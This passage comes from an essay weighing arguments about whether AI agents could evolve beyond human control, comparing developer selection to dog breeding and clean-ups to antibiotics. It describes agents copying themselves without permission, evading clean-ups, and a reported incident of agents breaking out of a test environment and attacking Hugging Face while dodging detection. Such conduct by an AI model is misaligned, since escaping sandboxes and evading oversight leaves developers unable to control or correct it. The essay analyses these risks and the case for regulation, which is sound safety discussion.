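The comparison with dog breeding is less reassuring if a single failure can be catastrophic. A breeder could discard a dog that bit someone and lose little by finding out late. If a refund agent fails disastrously once in a million requests, a test of 100,000 requests has less than a one in ten chance of catching the failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million requests. A developer who sees the failure can refuse to release the agent, which keeps it off the market with one decision instead of hundreds of rounds of selection. But the developer can't deliberately remove a trait that the test doesn't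 reveal.

Partial control can even favour the traits it is meant to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare it to antibiotics, which promote resistance when they fail to kill every bacterium. This can take very few rounds when the difference in survival is large. Suppose that agents are copying themselves without permission, and that each round a clean-up removes half of the detectable copies but none of the undetectable ones. If one copy in a million is undetectable at first, about half are undetectable after 20 rounds. A laboratory that discards the failures and builds their replacements from a trusted version avoids this effect, because the replacements aren't copied from the undetected agents.

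Boudry agrees with this argument for systems that reproduce on their own. He expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or malice, and thinks they would be very hard to eradicate. He predicts a long contest rather than a catastrophe, similar to the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Domesticated AI systems would help hunt down those that got loose.

The two sides disagree mainly about how near that situation is. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks used to select which of its agents produce successors. He contrasts it with Tierra, a digital environment where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without human-set goals, and where parasites evolved.

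A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, using a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. The incident is strong evidence that developers can lose control of what agents do, but weaker evidence for an ecosystem scenario, which would require copies that last, differ from one another and pass on their differences.

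Müller and colleagues argue that the possible harm is serious enough to justify regulation before anyone knows the timescale. Boudry distrusts the precautionary principle, which he blames for deaths from delayed vaccines and abandoned nuclear power, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks that evolution in the wild might need millions of rounds to produce an AI system with a drive for self-preservation. That may be right for a complex drive that has to evolve from nothing, but a trait that some agents already have, such as the ability to evade a clean-up, could spread in 20 rounds.
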